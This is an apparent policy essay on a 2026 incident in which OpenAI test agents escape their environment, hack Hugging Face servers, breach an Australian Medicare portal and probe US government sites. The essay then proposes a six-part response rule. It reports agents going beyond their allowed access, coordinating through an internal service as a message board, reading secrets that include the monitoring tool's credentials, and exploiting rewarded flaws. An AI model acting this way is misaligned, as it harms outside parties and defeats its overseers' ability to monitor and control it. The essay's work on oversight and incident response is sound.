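| 19–20 July | Took control of more of OpenAI's own systems | Investigated an alert, stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face's security team stopped them, and the company announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

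OpenAI also communicated poorly internally. The staff who handled the June alert had seen that agents were using the internal service as a message board, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand that this was happening or why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

### Disclosures and pauses

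OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it found the connection, and told the public a day later. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the prototype. On 18 August, it announced a wider slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. According to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026), the company did not answer questions about when the slowdown began.

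More incidents became public in September. MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026) describes how a spring breakout that OpenAI had not reported led to a hack of Wikipedia in Germany. On 5 September the company promised a framework for reporting such attacks. On 23 September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health system.

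Two days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also gone beyond their instructions on US government websites, and within hours it paused training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". On 28 September, OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

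Earlier in the year, OpenAI had given less weight to staff concerns. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries a *New York Times* report, published on 29 September, about two employees who emailed top executives months before the break-in, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time, and according to the employees, the company added no security measures. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

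The employees are anonymous, though the *Times* saw the messages. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the story, includes OpenAI's reply that it takes every report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns.

### The 84 days

TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) dates the Medicare breach to 18 June, 84 days before OpenAI emailed the Australian government on 10 September. But the two dates come from different time zones, and in Australian time the delay was just under 83 days.

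For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI did not know about the breach. It found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and test runs, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. The company then took at least another 29 days to email the agency. It used an address where members of the public report security flaws, and the agency's staff first looked at the email a day and a half later. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent. A response rule could have removed most of the 29-day delay, but shortening the first 54 days would have required better monitoring, and the government was largely responsible for the last nine.

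### A rule in six parts

The following rule applies the lessons of the earlier sections to a company that trains and tests AI agents.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Our staff confirm that an agent has acted outside its test environment. A suspected case counts as confirmed if nobody has disproved it within 24 hours. |
| Action | The head of safety stops every run that uses the same model or the same environment, and tells the owner of any outside system the agent entered. Runs restart only when the outside assessor agrees that the way out is closed. |
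| Deadline | Four hours to stop the runs, three days to tell the owner and 30 days to publish an account. |
| Who verifies | An outside assessor who can read the logs publishes a finding on whether we met each deadline. |
| Escape clause | The head of safety may keep one named run going for up to three days if stopping it would endanger people or destroy evidence. We publish the decision within a day and forfeit $10 million. |
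| Amendment lock | We give six months' notice before loosening this rule, and never loosen it during an open incident. The assessor decides when an incident is over. |

The $10 million is a guess, since outsiders don't know what three more days of a run are worth to OpenAI. OpenAI also had no embedded assessors until November, so in May it would have had to appoint one first.

### Three triggers on the same timeline

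The trigger could instead be a capability threshold or harm to an outside party. The table compares the rule under each of the three triggers, with its other five parts unchanged.

| Trigger | Date it fires | Who had to know | What would have stopped | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold ("Critical" for cybersecurity) | 7 August | Staff who rate models for danger | Work on Astra | Few, but each could halt major training for weeks |
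| Confirmed action outside the test environment | About 26 May, then 27 June and 5 July | The team that saw the access, then the staff on call | All runs with the same model or environment | Many, and costly unless someone checks them first |
| Harm to an outside party | 20 July | Investigators in touch with Hugging Face | Tests that OpenAI stopped anyway | Very few |

The capability threshold would not have helped Hugging Face. Astra, a model that took no part in the break-in, would have triggered it 25 days after the break-in ended. The prototype was never going to be released, so a threshold checked only before release would not have applied to it. Europe's reporting rules may not cover the prototype either, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

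A lower threshold would have triggered the rule sooner, but the rule would still have relied on a dangerous test. The models escaped while OpenAI was measuring how well they could hack. Test scores are also meaningless when models steal the answers.

The second trigger fires 46 days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. OpenAI trained the prototype during the weeks when agents could leave each other messages and get online, and its agents then found a new way to do both in July. Constantin adds that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Stopping the runs in late May would have cut off the agents' internet access, and it might also have let OpenAI correct these rewards before the prototype learned more from them.

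If the company had missed that chance, the rule would have applied again on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI did act on 5 July. It took the damaged service offline, closed the known ways out and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet within about a day. Under the rule, the outside assessor would have had to approve the restart. She might have approved it, because the agents' next way out used a flaw nobody knew about. But she would probably have asked about the message board, which the staff on call had already seen.

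This trigger is also the most expensive. Much of OpenAI's training and testing ran in the same kind of environment, and when the company paused such work after the break-in, it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". False alarms would add to those costs and delays, so the rule is practical only because staff have to confirm a case first. They also have to check flags within the 24 hours.

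A harm trigger produces few false alarms but depends on someone noticing the harm and tracing it to the right company. Hugging Face noticed but did not know whose agents had attacked it, so the rule would have fired nine days after the break-in began. Australia's government did not notice at all. It can also be unclear what counts as harm. On 26 May, agents used login details that people had accidentally made public to create files on Hugging Face. Nobody seems to have lost anything, and OpenAI found no sign that this incident contributed to the July break-in.

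### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

OpenAI has since adopted something close to the second trigger. When its monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to pause the activity". That is much faster than four hours. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

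An alert alone would not have been enough, since staff had received one on 27 June. The more important change is that staff now need a reason to let the test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. But the June alert detected real activity, which staff could explain because they knew which test had caused it. The new rule should therefore state that knowing the cause of an alert is not a reason to continue.

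The thirty-minute rule also has no outside verifier, no penalty for breaking it and no restriction on changing it. OpenAI's wording leaves some room for discretion too, because its technical report describes the staff who receive the most severe alerts as having "the option to end the relevant experiments".

### The advantage of hindsight

After an accident, it is easy to write a rule that would have prevented it, but in one respect the second trigger needs no hindsight. OpenAI had built the environment to control the agents' access to the internet, so it had already decided that this boundary mattered. It hadn't told the public what it would do if an agent crossed it.

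Hindsight makes 26 May look more important than it did at the time. OpenAI's report concentrates on the signs that preceded the break-in. If its staff saw 50 similar escapes that spring and 49 led to no harm, the rule would have stopped work 50 times. A fairer test would apply the rule to a full year of logs, including the months when nothing went wrong, but only OpenAI or an assessor with access to them could run it.

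The second trigger is also too specific to the Hugging Face case. Anthropic and Meta disclosed hacks by their own models that summer, but according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), only OpenAI's model had escaped from a closed test. The others already had internet access, on purpose or by mistake. The trigger might also have missed the Medicare breach, because that agent was researching medical spending and may have had permission to go online for that task.

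A better trigger would be any action outside the limits people have set for an agent. This would cover all these cases but be harder to apply. Staff can usually tell whether an agent has left a closed environment, but they may disagree about whether an agent allowed to browse a government website has gone too far.

### When nobody notices

A response rule can't help with an incident that nobody has noticed. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face only well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it. The company's timeline supports this for the break-in itself. But its staff had noticed something wrong on 26 May, 27 June and 5 July, so in this case their response was a larger problem than detection.

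The objection is much stronger for the Medicare breach, which OpenAI missed for weeks. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal coding agents and the training runs it considered riskiest. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. This takes an estimated 20% or so of the computing power used by the activity being monitored. Monitoring can also fail if agents tamper with it. Constantin reports that the agents inside OpenAI's systems had read 956 stored secrets, including login details for the monitoring tool that raised the alarm.

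The trigger should therefore also accept credible reports from outsiders. Hugging Face found the July attack before OpenAI did. According to Condon, Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this. Under the 24-hour provision, OpenAI would have had to disprove such a report or stop the runs.

Employees need the same right. The two who emailed the executives were warning about poor monitoring, not about a particular escape, so their emails would not have triggered the rule. But they could have cited a published commitment when the executives told them the schedule came first.

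### Whether OpenAI's restraint was voluntary

The best argument for discretion is that OpenAI slowed down without a rule like this one, and did more than the rule would have required. The rule would have stopped the prototype and the environment it ran in. OpenAI also paused the training of models that had nothing to do with the break-in, and it held back its largest training run and GPT-6.1 Astra, though no published deadline required it to.

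However, part of the August slowdown may have been OpenAI loosely following its published rule rather than choosing freely. Its framework already required a halt at the Critical level, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company called its new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The break-in and the danger rating came so close together that outsiders can't separate their effects.

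OpenAI was also under heavy pressure by then. State attorneys general had written to it on 4 August, two weeks before it announced the slowdown. The September pause came hours after the company disclosed its agents' behaviour on US government websites. In May and June, when only its own staff knew of any problem, OpenAI had let the work continue. Its managers may have learned from the break-in, or restraint may have become worthwhile only once the public was watching. The record fits both explanations, but they lead to different predictions about how OpenAI will respond to the next incident that only it knows about.

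Because OpenAI relied on discretion, each pause also had no set end. Saying that a pause will end "only when we are confident" gives customers no date to plan for and outsiders nothing to check.

### Did the restraint earn trust?

Hugging Face reacted more generously than anyone else. The Record quotes its chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent". In OpenAI's announcement, he thanked the company for its collaboration but added that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". He made these statements in July, so they reflect OpenAI's quick disclosure and help, not its later slowdown. Delangue also had reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI, because it had given Hugging Face special access to its models for security work and the two companies were still investigating together.

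State officials were less forgiving. A letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) complains that OpenAI never confirmed that its isolated test environment was isolated, and adds, "It was not." According to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*, fifteen attorneys general demanded that the company preserve every record of the incident. In Congress, supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act stepped up their efforts in August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office. OpenAI had by then paused work on Astra but had not yet announced the wider slowdown.

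OpenAI had few defenders, and not all of them praised its restraint. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Sam Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". President Trump opposed a general slowdown, saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". People who share his view had no reason to trust OpenAI more for pausing.

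Critics focused on what had happened before the pauses. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, blamed poor security and careless training, though he thought other AI companies were not much better. After the report about the ignored warnings, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) called for replacing the company's management.

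None of these reactions measures trust directly, and nobody can know how people would have judged the August slowdown if the September revelations had not followed. But the strongest complaints were about warnings that executives had dismissed and incidents that OpenAI had not reported, and a longer pause would not have addressed either.

Australia is the clearest case. Albanese called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable", and Associated Press' *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that he said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the incident strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and set out how it would "rebuild trust with the Australian people". White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*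 reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also apologised to members of parliament.

If the trigger had been broad enough to cover the breach, the three-day deadline would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government by 15 August, 26 days before it sent the email. Albanese would still have been angry about the breach, but would have had much less reason to complain about the delay. Meeting that deadline would have been a very small burden on OpenAI compared with two weeks without training.
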